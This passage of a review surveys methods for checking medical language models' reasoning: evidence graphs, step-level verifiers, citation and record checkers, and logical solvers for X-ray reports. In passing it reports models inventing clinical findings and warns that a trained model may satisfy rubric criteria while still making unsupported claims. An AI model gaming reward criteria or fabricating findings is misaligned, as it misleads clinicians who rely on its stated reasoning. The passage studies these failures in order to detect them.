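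Three models also graded the reasoning behind correct answers, and MedCEG averaged 8.64 out of 10, against 7.89 for the next best. AlphaMed-8B, which was trained only with rewards for correct answers, matched MedCEG's 75.4% on the MedQA exam questions, but its reasoning scored much lower, including 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence.

The reference graphs also have faults. The extraction prompt includes an instruction to add clinically essential steps missing from the text, such as a biopsy between a lump and a cancer diagnosis, so a graph can contain a test that isn't in the explanation. The prompt's rule for merging synonyms can also turn "the patient's mass" into "invasive ductal carcinoma". This merges a finding with a conclusion and erases the inference between them, which is the step that most needs checking.

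Walking backwards from the answer can also lose evidence. The sample output in the extraction prompt describes a woman with a hard breast mass and a biopsy that confirms cancer. Its arrows follow the grammar of each triplet, so "biopsy was performed on mass" points from the biopsy to the mass. A program walking backwards from the cancer reaches the biopsy and the patient but not the mass, which was the reason for the biopsy. Diseases that the doctor ruled out can disappear in the same way, because an arrow that ends at a rejected disease doesn't lead to the correct one. Reasoning that excludes dangerous alternatives may therefore earn little reward.

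The reasoning score also does not penalise additions. All three measures assess how much of the reference graph the response covers, so a response that covers it fully scores no lower if it also invents a blood result. The invented AFP result in the teratoma case would not have reduced the model's reward.

### Reasoning in parallel branches

When a model works through a differential diagnosis, everything it has written about the first disease is still in its context when it considers the second. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedVerse* that an early wrong guess can distort the reasoning that follows, and they built a system that keeps the reasoning about each disease separate.

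The model first writes several lines of reasoning from the findings to possible answers. It turns these into a numbered plan that lists each step and the earlier steps it depends on. A program reads the plan and starts each step once the steps it depends on are complete. Steps that run at the same time have no access to one another's text. If a step draws on two branches, the program waits for both and joins their text. Once all the steps are done, the model writes its conclusion.

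Chen and colleagues trained two small general-purpose models on 13,904 examples in this format, built from paths through a medical knowledge graph (a database of linked medical facts). Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35.3% to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. HuatuoGPT-o1 averaged 42.7% but still scored higher on MedQA, at 72.4% against 66.4%. An ordinary sequential model trained on the same examples scored 2.4 points lower than the parallel design, so at least half of the improvement probably came from the examples.

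The design also delivered complete answers 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast. With long outputs, the system produced about 17 tokens (small pieces of text) per second instead of 10, a gain of 69%. It can't speed up the planning, which takes 39% of total time, or the 3% of cases that form a single chain.

The branches are less independent than they look because the planning stage gives each one access to the initial lines of reasoning, which already name the possible answers. When Chen and colleagues removed those lines and had the model draw its graph directly, accuracy on one hard benchmark fell from 19.3% to 17.4%, below the sequential model's 18.4%. The model apparently has to reason sequentially before it can draw a useful graph, so the graph partly restates reasoning already done.

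Separate branches may not be separate arguments either. In a printed example about an overactive thyroid, one branch considers high-dose potassium iodide and the other considers high-dose therapeutic iodine. These are nearly the same treatment, and both branches lead to a reduced blood supply to the gland, so a reader who counts arrows would count one argument twice.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade the steps on 50 very hard biomedical questions. It graded only 41.3% of the arrows in the graphs as correct, compared with 35.8% for sequential reasoning. The rate of high-risk errors fell from 11.4% with sequential reasoning to 5.7% with the graphs. The share of correct arrows would presumably be higher on easier questions.

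### Graphs drawn from finished text

A second model can turn existing reasoning into a graph. This works on any model's trace and on explanations written by people. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), for example, used GPT-5 to compare how humans and models explain why a biomedical claim misuses the study it cites.

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, used the approach to examine whether models reason similarly about similar patients. Researchers who study clinical reasoning think that experienced doctors rely on schemas, reusable mental patterns that link a type of problem to its likely causes and the findings that tell those causes apart. If models had something similar, their graphs for two related cases should be more alike than their graphs for two unrelated ones.

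Five models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each worked through 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, producing 750 traces. One prompt requested only a differential diagnosis with probabilities. Another had the model argue against its leading diagnosis before revising it. The third, called structured reflection, had the model summarise the problem, weigh the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and then defend or change its diagnosis.

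GPT-5.4 turned every trace into a graph, with an average of 47 points and 59 arrows. There are five types of points: clinical features, diagnoses, general descriptions such as "acute-onset", findings that discriminate between diagnoses, and references to medical evidence. There are seven types of arrows. A finding can support a diagnosis, count against it, discriminate between two diagnoses or trigger a reflection, and a reflection can promote a diagnosis, demote it or leave it unchanged.

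Patel, a physician, compared 30 of the graphs with their traces and found that 98.4% of the arrows were correct and that the graphs captured 94.8% of the relationships in the text. At those rates, an average graph has about one wrong arrow and is missing about three. The extraction rules also forbid points without arrows, so the weight loss in the invented case above would be left out of the graph instead of appearing as an unused point.

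Patel then compared the graphs in pairs, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Across all models and prompts, the score averaged 0.475 for related cases and 0.472 for unrelated ones. Patel also compared different models' graphs of the same case. The score averaged 0.488 when both models had the correct diagnosis and 0.484 when both were wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Unstable reasoning or a weak measure

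Patel concludes that the models diagnose well but less consistently than experts, and that the measure is too unreliable to prove the models lack schemas. How the score is built suggests that the measure is the larger problem. This table shows how the score of 0.456 for related cases under structured reflection is calculated when the comparison includes pairs from different models.

| What the score compares | Weight | Similarity | Contribution |
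|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of arrow types | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.306 |
| Share of discriminating arrows | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.098 |
| General descriptions | 0.10 | about 0.5 | about 0.05 |
| Diagnoses | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Clinical features | 0.15 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |

Diagnoses and clinical features account for 45% of the weighting but only about 0.3% of the score. Nearly all the rest comes from the form of the graphs, which varies little between cases because the same rules produced them all. The general descriptions also add little information, because about half of the pairs had none in either graph and the score counted that as a perfect match. When Patel shuffled the labels on the points at random, the similarity was 0.466, slightly higher than for real pairs of related cases.

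The figures for correct and wrong diagnoses support the same conclusion. When two models read about the same patient and both name the right disease, their graphs must share at least that disease, and probably many findings. Yet these pairs scored 0.488, hardly more than the 0.472 for one model on two unrelated patients. A measure that barely separates these situations can't show whether correct and wrong diagnoses rest on different reasoning. Even a better measure would be limited, because two models that make the same mistake can produce very similar graphs.

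Differences in wording explain part of the problem. The extraction copies terms from the trace, so "fever" and "raised temperature" count as different findings. Patel tried matching terms by meaning, but the overlap in clinical features rose only from 0.002 to 0.003. The matching may have been too strict, or the cases may have had little in common. Two patients with unusual lung diseases can have different findings, so good reasoning about them should differ too.

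Patel also found a faint sign of consistency when comparing only the clinical content. Related cases scored higher than unrelated ones for every model and prompt, and 7 of the 15 differences passed a strict statistical test. But the scores were tiny (0.0021 for related cases and 0.0006 for unrelated ones), and extracting the same trace twice gave a content similarity of only 0.43. A better study would translate findings into standard medical codes, run each model several times on the same patient and give the same cases to experienced doctors.

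### Which structure to use

A hospital's options depend first on whether it can retrain the model. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a review of 60 studies, describes training as costly and limited by the supply of good reasoning examples, and prompts as cheap and flexible. MedCEG's reinforcement learning took three days on eight high-end processors for a model with only eight billion parameters, not counting the work of building the graphs. A hospital that rents a leading model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still write a prompt or build graphs from the output.

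Graphs that a second model draws from a finished reasoning trace suit audits and research, because an assessor can use them to compare many models without changing any of them. They are less suitable for advice about a patient who is waiting, because the second model adds its own errors, and a clinician who finds a wrong arrow has to return to the trace to see which model made the mistake. Parallel branches mainly offer speed, which matters more in an emergency department than in a weekly case review.

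Every graph also loses detail. An arrow from "cough" to "pneumonia" omits the doubt, the date and the change of mind in "Possible early pneumonia, less likely since yesterday's scan." A hospital can avoid some of this loss by attaching the original sentence to each point, but this makes the display longer. Separate experiments are needed to test whether clinicians find errors faster in a structured display.

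For most clinical uses, a short form that the model fills in is probably the best place to start. Each finding would have a number, a date and a link to its entry in the record, and each conclusion would list the numbers of the findings it rests on. A diagnosis would also need a space for the dangerous diseases considered and the findings against them. A program could then detect unsupported conclusions, missing entries and old results, and the model would not need retraining.

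A model can still fill in the form and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. A program can catch the most obvious cases by checking that every drug and diagnosis in the final answer also appears in the form, and that the answer addresses the drug the patient asked about. Either check would have stopped the answer about hydrocodone.

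## Checking each reasoning step against medical evidence

A program can check the structure of a model's reasoning, but not whether the findings support the diagnosis. Clinicians can judge that but can't read every reasoning trace, so researchers have trained language models, called verifiers, to review some of them.

### How a verifier scores a step

A verifier is a language model that reads a question and a reasoning trace divided into steps. After each step, it produces a plus for correct or a minus for wrong. To do this, it first computes a raw score for each symbol it could write next. Software then converts the raw scores for plus (*a*) and minus (*b*) into the probability of a plus, eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is the step's score. For example, raw scores of 2 for plus and 0 for minus give 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. Steps that score below 0.5 are usually flagged.

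*Med-PRM* scores a whole trace by its lowest step score, so a trace with steps at 0.97, 0.94, 0.31 and 0.88 scores 0.31. The average, 0.78, would obscure the low score, even though one bad step can ruin a diagnosis. The drawback of using the lowest score is that a single false alarm gives a sound trace a low score, and a longer trace has more steps where a false alarm can occur.

An outcome reward model is simpler. It gives the whole trace one score and learns from traces marked right or wrong by their final answers. Exam questions come with an answer key, so the marking takes almost no work. But marking by final answer counts good steps as wrong when a later mistake leads to a wrong answer. It also counts an invented finding as right if the final answer is correct, as in the teratoma case. A process reward model avoids both problems by learning from a label on every step.

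Having doctors label the steps is expensive. Researchers working on mathematics found a cheaper method, in which a model continues the reasoning several times from a given step. The step's label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. A cruder version labels the step 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A sound step in a hard problem can get a low label because the model keeps making mistakes in later steps.

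### Labels from retrieved guidelines

An exam question in *Med-PRM* shows how the labels can differ. A 46-year-old woman has double vision, eye pain, weight loss and an enlarged thyroid gland, and the task is to identify the cause of her eye complaints. The answer is a build-up of sugar-containing molecules behind the eyes, part of the immune reaction in Graves' disease. The model's trace first correctly connects her bulging eyes with thyroid disease. Steps 5 and 6 then attribute her complaints to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, which can pull back the eyelids but doesn't explain double vision.

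Judging the steps by the final answer marks them all wrong. The continuation method does little better, scoring the first two steps 0 and 0.125 even though both are sound. Medical experts marked those two steps right and steps 5 and 6 wrong. A judge model with access to a retrieved passage marked these four steps the same way. According to the passage, lid retraction occurs in every kind of overactive thyroid, but double vision occurs only in Graves' disease.

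Yun and colleagues used this judge to label their training data. A search program retrieves the 32 most relevant documents from clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference library and a collection on rare diseases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then reads as many of them as fit in its input, along with the question, the correct answer and the trace, and labels each step 1 or 0. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20. The verifier, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, learns to predict these labels from the same material, except the correct answer.

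The labels depend partly on the answer key. The judge's instructions for wrong solutions require a score of 0 for any explanation that doesn't match the correct answer. Applied strictly, this rule would bring back some of the faults of judging by outcome, although Gemini still passed good early steps in the Graves' example.

Yun and colleagues compared the labels with 180 step labels from a physician and two senior medical students. The correlation was 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones, where 1 would be perfect. For the two versions of the continuation method, the correlation on hard questions was only 0.34 and 0.31. The comparison covers only six questions, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the gap on hard questions is wide.

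In the main experiments, the verifier helped to choose between answers. A single attempt by Llama-3.1-8B got 68.8% of MedQA exam questions right on average. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 74.9%, and weighting each vote by the verifier's score for the reasoning trace raised it to 78.2%, so most of the improvement came from voting alone. Weighted voting reached 80.4% with Meerkat-8B, a model already trained for medicine.

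### Searching while judging

*Med-PRM* retrieves documents once per question, before it judges any steps. At inference, the search query contains the question and one randomly chosen trace, so the retrieved passages may fit that trace's reasoning but not cover a drug that another trace mentions.

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med-TIV, a verifier that writes a comment on the reasoning, searches a collection of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, reads the results, and repeats this until it gives a verdict. A human reader can see which passages it retrieved and what it wrote about them. Its comments may point to a bad step, but it gives one verdict on the whole trace rather than scoring each step.

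Its training signal is correspondingly coarse. The verifier receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the required format, 0.25 for a correct verdict with too many answer markers, and 0 otherwise. Before each round of training, it judges every candidate trace eight times. Traces that it always judges correctly or always misjudges are dropped, because it would learn little from them. Each round uses 20,000 traces, compared with about 111,000 for Med-PRM.

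Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to generate up to 32 reasoning traces for each question, discarded the ones that Med-TIV rejected and chose the final answer by a vote over the rest. Accuracy on MedQA was 61.0% for a single attempt, 66.4% for a plain vote, 70.0% with Med-PRM and 75.3% with Med-TIV. Med-TIV still reached 72.1% with only four traces per question, so it needs much less compute to reach a given accuracy.

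Little of this improvement came from searching. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained in the same way but without search raised Qwen's score to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. For AlphaMed-7B, the scores were 76.1% without search and 77.1% with it. Most of the improvement seems to have come from training the verifier to judge reasoning. Exam questions may understate the value of search, though, because they mostly test settled knowledge that the verifier already has. Search should help more with questions about a drug approved last month, if the collection includes it, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines.

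The reward does not depend on the verifier's comments. A verifier that reaches the right verdict after citing an irrelevant passage receives the same reward as one that finds the real error. Clinicians should therefore treat the comments as leads to follow up rather than as an explanation of why the verifier reached its verdict.

### Rewarding the stages of evidence-based medicine

Doctors who practise evidence-based medicine learn to work in five stages. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, turned those stages into criteria and used them to train the model that does the reasoning, where Med-PRM and Med-TIV train a separate checker. Each stage has three criteria, of which these are examples:

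- Ask: the model narrows the problem to a specific question before it searches.
- Acquire: the search query keeps any detail that would change the answer, such as "in children".
- Appraise: every cited passage supports the claim attached to it, with cause and effect the right way round.
- Apply: the model compares the patients in the passage with the patient in the question.
- Assess: the model names a tempting first diagnosis and the finding that counts against it.

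Clinicians helped write 26 initial criteria, which a model used to score 300 reasoning traces. An automatic procedure then merged criteria that nearly always agreed, rewrote those that rarely applied, and dropped those that almost all traces met or almost all failed. Fifteen criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores the opening step on its question, a search on its query, and a step that follows a search on how it uses the results. The training software compares each step's score with scores from other attempts that had reached a similar point, then adds 0.05 times the result of this comparison to the signal for a correct final answer.

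Even at that low weight, the step scores made a large difference. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 52.5% on seven benchmarks with search but no extra training. Rewarding only final answers raised the average to 56.5%, and FaithMed raised it to 61.2%. For a smaller version, the figures were 38.6%, 41.0% and 47.8%. Most of FaithMed's advantage over rewarding only final answers disappeared when every step in a trace shared one combined score, and the two models' averages fell to 56.8% and 41.5%. With a shared score, a poor search is rewarded when careful reading follows it, so training doesn't clearly show the model which step to change.

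The trained models still met few of the later criteria. The larger one scored 90.4% for asking and 53.9% for acquiring evidence, but 41.4% for applying it and 19.1% for assessing the conclusion. Training had rewarded these same criteria, so the scores can rise without the reasoning improving as much. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. They use "faithful" to mean supported by evidence, and their results don't establish whether the written reasons produced the answers.

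### A benchmark of planted errors

A clinician who relies on a verifier to check advice needs to know how many faulty steps it finds and how many sound ones it wrongly flags. Wu and colleagues built *MedPRMBench* to measure both.

The researchers began with seven sets of medical questions and kept those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong at least half the time. Experts had written the reasoning for about 57% of the test questions, and models wrote the rest. For questions without expert reasoning, the researchers turned the model's text into an evidence graph, much as in MedCEG. They marked which steps were prerequisites or safety checks, then had three models insert errors of one to three types into each chain. A program compared the original and altered texts to confirm which steps had changed.

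Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. In nearly all cases, one physician annotated the case and another checked it. Pairs of physicians who worked independently reached a kappa of 0.69. The released test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain and a faulty one, and 113,910 labelled steps in all. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

In the review, a physician's correction counted only if at least two of three models agreed with it, and the researchers dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed that vote. Some of those corrections were presumably mistaken. Others may have identified errors that doctors can detect but models can't, which are the errors a hospital would most want in the test.

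The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for sound steps:

PRMScore = ½ F1(wrong steps) + ½ F1(sound steps)

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the verifier's verdicts of a given kind that are right, and recall is the share of the steps of that kind that the verifier finds.

Suppose a verifier checks a chain of ten steps, three of them wrong, and flags two of the wrong steps and one sound one. For wrong steps, its precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.667. It accepts the other seven steps, six of which are sound, so for sound steps its precision and recall are both 6/7 and F1 is 0.857. The PRMScore is the mean of the two F1 scores, (0.667 + 0.857) / 2, or 0.762. A verifier that accepted every step would have an F1 of 0 for wrong steps and 0.824 for sound ones,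 so its PRMScore would be 0.412.

GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of the general-purpose models that Wu and colleagues prompted to act as critics. Qwen3-8B, which they trained on their own training questions, scored 86.6%. This table's two middle columns are more informative than the score.

| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
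| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0% |

GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors than the trained verifier did, but it scored lower because it also flagged about a quarter of the sound steps. A busy clinician would soon learn to ignore those flags. QwQ-32B found more errors than any other model in the table, but it did so by flagging nearly every step. A hospital shouldn't treat 75.4% as the limit for an untrained critic, because GPT-5.4 scored about 80.6% on a subset of the questions with a different output format, and newer models now exist.

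The trained verifier raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of fully correct chains, but it rejected 4.8% of the sound steps in faulty chains. The wrongly rejected steps probably come mostly after a real error. A reader can tolerate these false alarms because in 89.0% of faulty chains, the first step the verifier flagged was the first wrong one.

A verifier that is better at finding bad steps isn't necessarily better at choosing good answers. When Wu and colleagues used their verifier to pick the best of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, it got 73.1% right, two points below a plain vote. Med-PRM, which did much worse at finding errors, got 77.0% on the same task with the same model. Someone buying a verifier to warn clinicians shouldn't choose it by how much it improves exam scores.

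### Missing steps

The trained verifier caught some types of error far more often than others. The table lists all 14 types, how the researchers inserted each one, and the share of affected steps the verifier flagged.

| Type of error | Method of insertion | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Delete a necessary step | 53.4% |
| False medical fact | Replace a fact | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | Remove the check | 68.8% |
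| Inconsistency | Introduce a contradiction | 71.3% |
| Wrong sequence | Reverse the order of causes or events | 73.6% |
| Unsuitable for the patient | Ignore the patient's context | 81.0% |
| Narrow differential | Cut the list of possible diseases | 84.9% |
| Overconfidence | Insert an overconfident claim | 86.3% |
| Invented finding | Fabricate a detail | 86.4% |
| Circular argument | Use the conclusion to support itself | 91.5% |
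| Redundancy | Insert an unnecessary step | 94.6% |
| Distraction | Insert misleading or irrelevant detail | 95.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | Reject other reasonable treatments | 96.8% |
| Wrong number | Alter a value | 97.5% |

Errors are easiest to find when they add something odd to the text. When a step is deleted, the error label has to go on a step that remains. For example, if the deleted step is a kidney test that should come before a scan, the label could go on the order for the scan. That order can look normal, so to flag it, the verifier has to apply the rule that the test comes first and detect that no earlier step mentions it.

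Training on examples of a given type of error helps a model detect it. Wu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size with and without chains that contained each type. Including chains with missing prerequisites raised detection of that error by 7.4 points, and including chains with missing safety checks raised detection of those by 20.2 points. False alarms on correct chains rose by only 1.3 and 1.6 points, respectively. The overall score, PRMScore, didn't change for prerequisites and rose by only 0.6 for safety checks, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen almost no reason to include these examples.

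Verifiers built for mathematics are no substitute for checking steps against medical evidence. The best one that Wu and colleagues tested found 31.7% of the wrong steps. For a procedure with known requirements, a written list of them is probably safer than any of these verifiers, because a program can check for each item by name.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from the errors models make unprompted. Two of their experiments suggest that the difference matters.

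In one, they trained a simple program that weighs the words in a single step, without access to the question or the rest of the chain. They matched wrong and sound steps for length and position so that the program couldn't use those as clues, and it still scored 67.6%. Some wrong steps are absurd even in isolation, but many medical errors are wrong only for a particular patient, and the program had no access to the patient's case. It probably detected some of those errors from the wording of the inserted text.

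The other experiment replaced each question with one about a different patient and left the reasoning unchanged. A verifier that compared each step with the case should then have rejected many steps it had accepted, since they now referred to findings the patient didn't have. The trained verifier changed its verdict on only 3.3% of steps, partly because general medical statements stay true whoever the patient is. Even so, the result means that the verifier largely judges whether a chain reads well by itself. Its 86.4% success with invented findings is therefore weak evidence that it would catch an invented blood result in a hospital, where the only sign may be that the laboratory never reported one.

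Its agreement with the labels is also suspiciously high. Judging from the published figures, it matched the labels on about 88% of the steps in faulty chains, which is more often than two physicians working independently agreed. It may have learned patterns in how models inserted the errors, as well as some medicine. It found 81.3% of wrong steps in chains that experts had written but only 69.1% in chains that models had written from the start, which are closer to what a hospital would be checking.

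An assessor can test for this quickly by running the swap on any verifier under consideration. A better but slower test would be to have clinicians label a few hundred reasoning steps from the hospital's own model, leaving in whatever errors it made, and compare the verifier's flags with their labels.

### Whether the source supports the statement

A verifier that barely uses the case needs a second checker that only compares the model's text with sources and the patient record. This checker splits the text into single statements, finds the source or record entry for each one, and determines whether that entry supports the statement. This question is narrower and easier to answer than whether a reasoning step is correct, because it requires only the statement and the text found for it.

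SourceCheckup checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues described it in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). They asked seven models 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support. So a real link to a respectable website is poor evidence that the website supports the claim.

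VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues also introduced in 2025, compares statements with the patient's own record. For each statement, it retrieves related entries from the clinical notes and has a model judge whether they support it. Unlike a search for quotations, the model can recognise that an entry reading "no black stools" contradicts a claim that the patient had them. In tests on summaries of hospital stays, VeriFact agreed with a reference standard from clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, while the best agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%. The comparison slightly favours VeriFact, because the reference standard combined several clinicians' judgments and settled their disagreements, which makes it more consistent than one clinician's opinion.

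FaithMed uses a similar check during training. A step fails its citation criterion if even one cited passage doesn't support the claim, if the step reverses a relationship that the passage describes, or if the claim needs an inference that the step doesn't spell out. Training with this criterion should lead the model to produce fewer bad citations, but a hospital would still need to check for the ones that remain.

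These checks examine only what the model wrote, so they can't find what it left out. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, every statement in it may still be supported. Finding the omission requires listing the entries in the record that must appear, then looking for each one in the summary.

A supported reasoning step can also be false. If a nurse entered one patient's weight in another patient's record, a dose based on that weight would have support in the record but could still do harm.

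### Old sources and conflicting ones

A reasoning step can follow its source and still give outdated advice, as in a case that Zhang, Sun and colleagues present as a success. A 12-year-old has leprosy with four numb patches of skin. An untrained model chooses three drugs, the adult regimen for the form of the disease with many patches. FaithMed's model finds a passage that puts the dividing line between the two forms at six patches, classifies the child's disease as the milder form, and recommends two drugs, rifampicin and dapsone. It rejects any option that adds a third, clofazimine.

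The trained model's reasoning is much better than the untrained model's. But in 2018 the World Health Organization began to recommend all three drugs for both forms of leprosy, with a shorter course for the milder one. Under that guideline, the untrained model picked the right drugs for a bad reason, and the trained model reasoned carefully from an outdated passage. A verifier given the same passage would approve every step of the trained model's reasoning. Not every authority made the same change at the same time, so the correct verdict can also depend on the country.

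One of FaithMed's 15 criteria covers disagreement between sources, and a reasoning step meets it by naming the discrepancy. In its example, one passage recommends two tetanus doses in pregnancy and another recommends a course of three. Another criterion rewards giving more weight to the most direct or authoritative source, but none of them covers a source's age. A hospital could handle much of the problem of conflicting and outdated sources outside the model by labelling each document with its date, its country and what has replaced it, and by removing guidelines as they lapse. It would also have to recheck the verifier's training labels, because a verifier that learned from old guidelines may keep applying them after they are removed from the collection.

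### Mistakes that the verifier shares

A verifier is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the reasoning model. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reasoning steps are wrong and the verifier misses one wrong step in five, so two errors get through. If five of the ten errors come from a false fact that both the reasoning model and the verifier learned in training, the verifier misses all five and one of the others. Six errors then get through, three times as many. The verifier's published score would not reveal this problem, because it was measured on planted errors, which don't come from false facts the reasoning model has learned.

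Such overlap is plausible because Med-PRM's verifier and the main model it checks both started as Llama-3.1-8B. In *MAPLE*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when one model votes over its own attempts, the most common answer can be a shared mistake, because the attempts share the model's blind spots. They replaced the vote with a medical process reward model, which picks a preferred answer to each test question, and then trained the reasoning model to produce that answer. The trained model scored 73.0% on MedQA, compared with 69.8% when a vote supplied the training target.

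This removes one source of shared error but may add another. Training rewards the reasoning model for matching the verifier's preferred answer, even when that answer is wrong, so each round can pass on mistakes that the verifier is then less able to catch. The improvement on MedQA also depended on still using the verifier to choose the final answer. With a plain vote, the retrained model scored 68.25%, the same as the original Llama.

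Neither Fan and colleagues nor the other verifier studies measured how many errors get through because the verifier makes the same mistake as the model it checks. A hospital could estimate this by running verifiers from two different developers on steps its clinicians have already labelled wrong. Using both verifiers would catch the errors that only one misses, but errors that both miss need a different kind of check, such as a retrieved guideline, a fixed rule or a clinician.

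## Checking conclusions with formal logic and coded guidelines

A fixed rule gives the same result on the same facts every time, and it contains a language model's mistakes only if someone writes them into it. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, can apply such rules. Before it can check a medical report, someone has to translate both the report and the relevant medical knowledge into logical statements. The solver very rarely makes a mistake, so nearly all errors come from this translation.

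### How a solver tests a conclusion

Suppose a model's report on a chest X-ray lists one finding, a blunted costophrenic angle. This angle is the sharp corner at the bottom of each lung, where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Fluid around the lung, which doctors call a pleural effusion, can collect there and fill the corner in. The report ends with two diagnoses, pleural effusion and pneumonia. The solver receives a fact and a rule:

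- The angle is blunted.
- If the angle is blunted, there is a pleural effusion.

The checking program tests whether the effusion follows from the fact and the rule by adding the opposite statement, "there is no pleural effusion", and running the solver. The fact, the rule and the added statement can't all be true, so the effusion follows, or in logical terms, the fact and the rule entail it. To test pneumonia, the program adds "there is no pneumonia" instead. These three statements can all be true, because neither the fact nor the rule involves pneumonia, so pneumonia doesn't follow.

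In effect, the solver looks for a possible patient who fits the facts and rules but doesn't have the disease. If it finds one, the diagnosis doesn't follow from those facts and rules.

The test goes wrong if the facts and rules already contradict one another. Adding a statement cannot remove the contradiction, so the solver appears to prove every diagnosis. This could happen if one rule makes two diagnoses incompatible and the findings trigger both. The program should therefore first run the solver on the facts and rules alone.

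### Seven models on chest X-rays

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) applied this test to seven models that can read images as well as text in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*. The models wrote reports on X-rays from five datasets, each with a findings section describing what the image shows and an impression section giving the diagnoses. Another language model turned the findings into true and false statements, a text search picked out the diagnoses, and the widely used solver Z3 ran the test. GPT-5.2 had drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians had corrected them.

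The method doesn't need a radiologist's report for comparison, so a hospital could run it on a new patient. Each possible diagnosis receives one of four verdicts:

| | Follows from the findings | Doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| In the impression | Supported | Unsupported |
| Not in the impression | Missed | Correctly excluded |

Singh and colleagues define two scores from these verdicts:

Soundness = supported / (supported + unsupported)

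Completeness = supported / (supported + missed)

In the example, the effusion is supported, the pneumonia is unsupported and the model missed nothing, so soundness is 1/2 and completeness is 1/1. If the impression had contained only the pneumonia, both scores would have been 0.

An unsupported diagnosis can still be right if, for example, the X-ray shows pneumonia that the model left out of its findings. Singh and colleagues also call unsupported diagnoses "hallucinated", which is a stronger claim than the test can establish.

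They set a soundness target of at least 0.99 for clinical use, and their results appear to show one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reaching it. But the reported soundness figures don't fit their formula. The figures instead match 1 minus the number of unsupported diagnoses divided by the number of all possible diagnoses, including those the model rightly left out. Most diseases are absent from most X-rays, so this calculation brings every score close to 1. The values that do fit the formulas are labeled precision and recall in the same results.

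| Model | Reported soundness | Soundness by the formula | Completeness by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.994 | 0.944 | 0.428 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.981 | 0.785 | 0.711 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.956 | 0.534 | 0.359 |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 0.956 | 0.475 | 0.200 |

No model reaches the target under the formula. About one in 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B's diagnoses lacks support, and the model omits more than half of the diagnoses that its own findings entail. More than half of Llava-Vicuna-7B's diagnoses lack support.

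### When the rule is wrong

Singh and colleagues give the step from a blunted angle to an effusion as an example of a "mathematically forced" conclusion. The conclusion follows only if the rule is true, and this rule is false for some patients. Radiopaedia's *Blunting of the costophrenic angle*, a reference page for radiologists, describes the sign as usually due to a small effusion but "far from pathognomonic", or far from proof of one. It also lists thickening of the lung's lining, scarring, partial collapse of the lung and emphysema as causes. Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Abnormalities* includes a long-term smoker with a blunt right angle who was diagnosed with lung cancer. A solver using the rule above would prove that this patient has an effusion.

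The reverse rule, that a sharp angle excludes an effusion, also fails. According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, up to a litre of fluid can collect without blunting the angle. The facts given to the solver can also depend on who reads the image. CDC's *Study Syllabus for Classification of Radiographs of Pneumoconioses*, a guide to classifying X-rays of dust-related lung disease, tells readers not to record minimal blunting, so a reader who follows it could report no blunting on an image where another reader reports some.

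A more accurate rule would be that a blunted angle means an effusion, thickening, scarring, partial collapse or emphysema. The solver can then find a possible patient with scarring and no effusion, so the effusion becomes unsupported. Soundness in the example falls from 1/2 to 0, although the report hasn't changed. Few findings prove a diagnosis alone, so accurate rules often let a solver prove very little. Rules that require several findings together partly solve this, but the model then has to report all of them.

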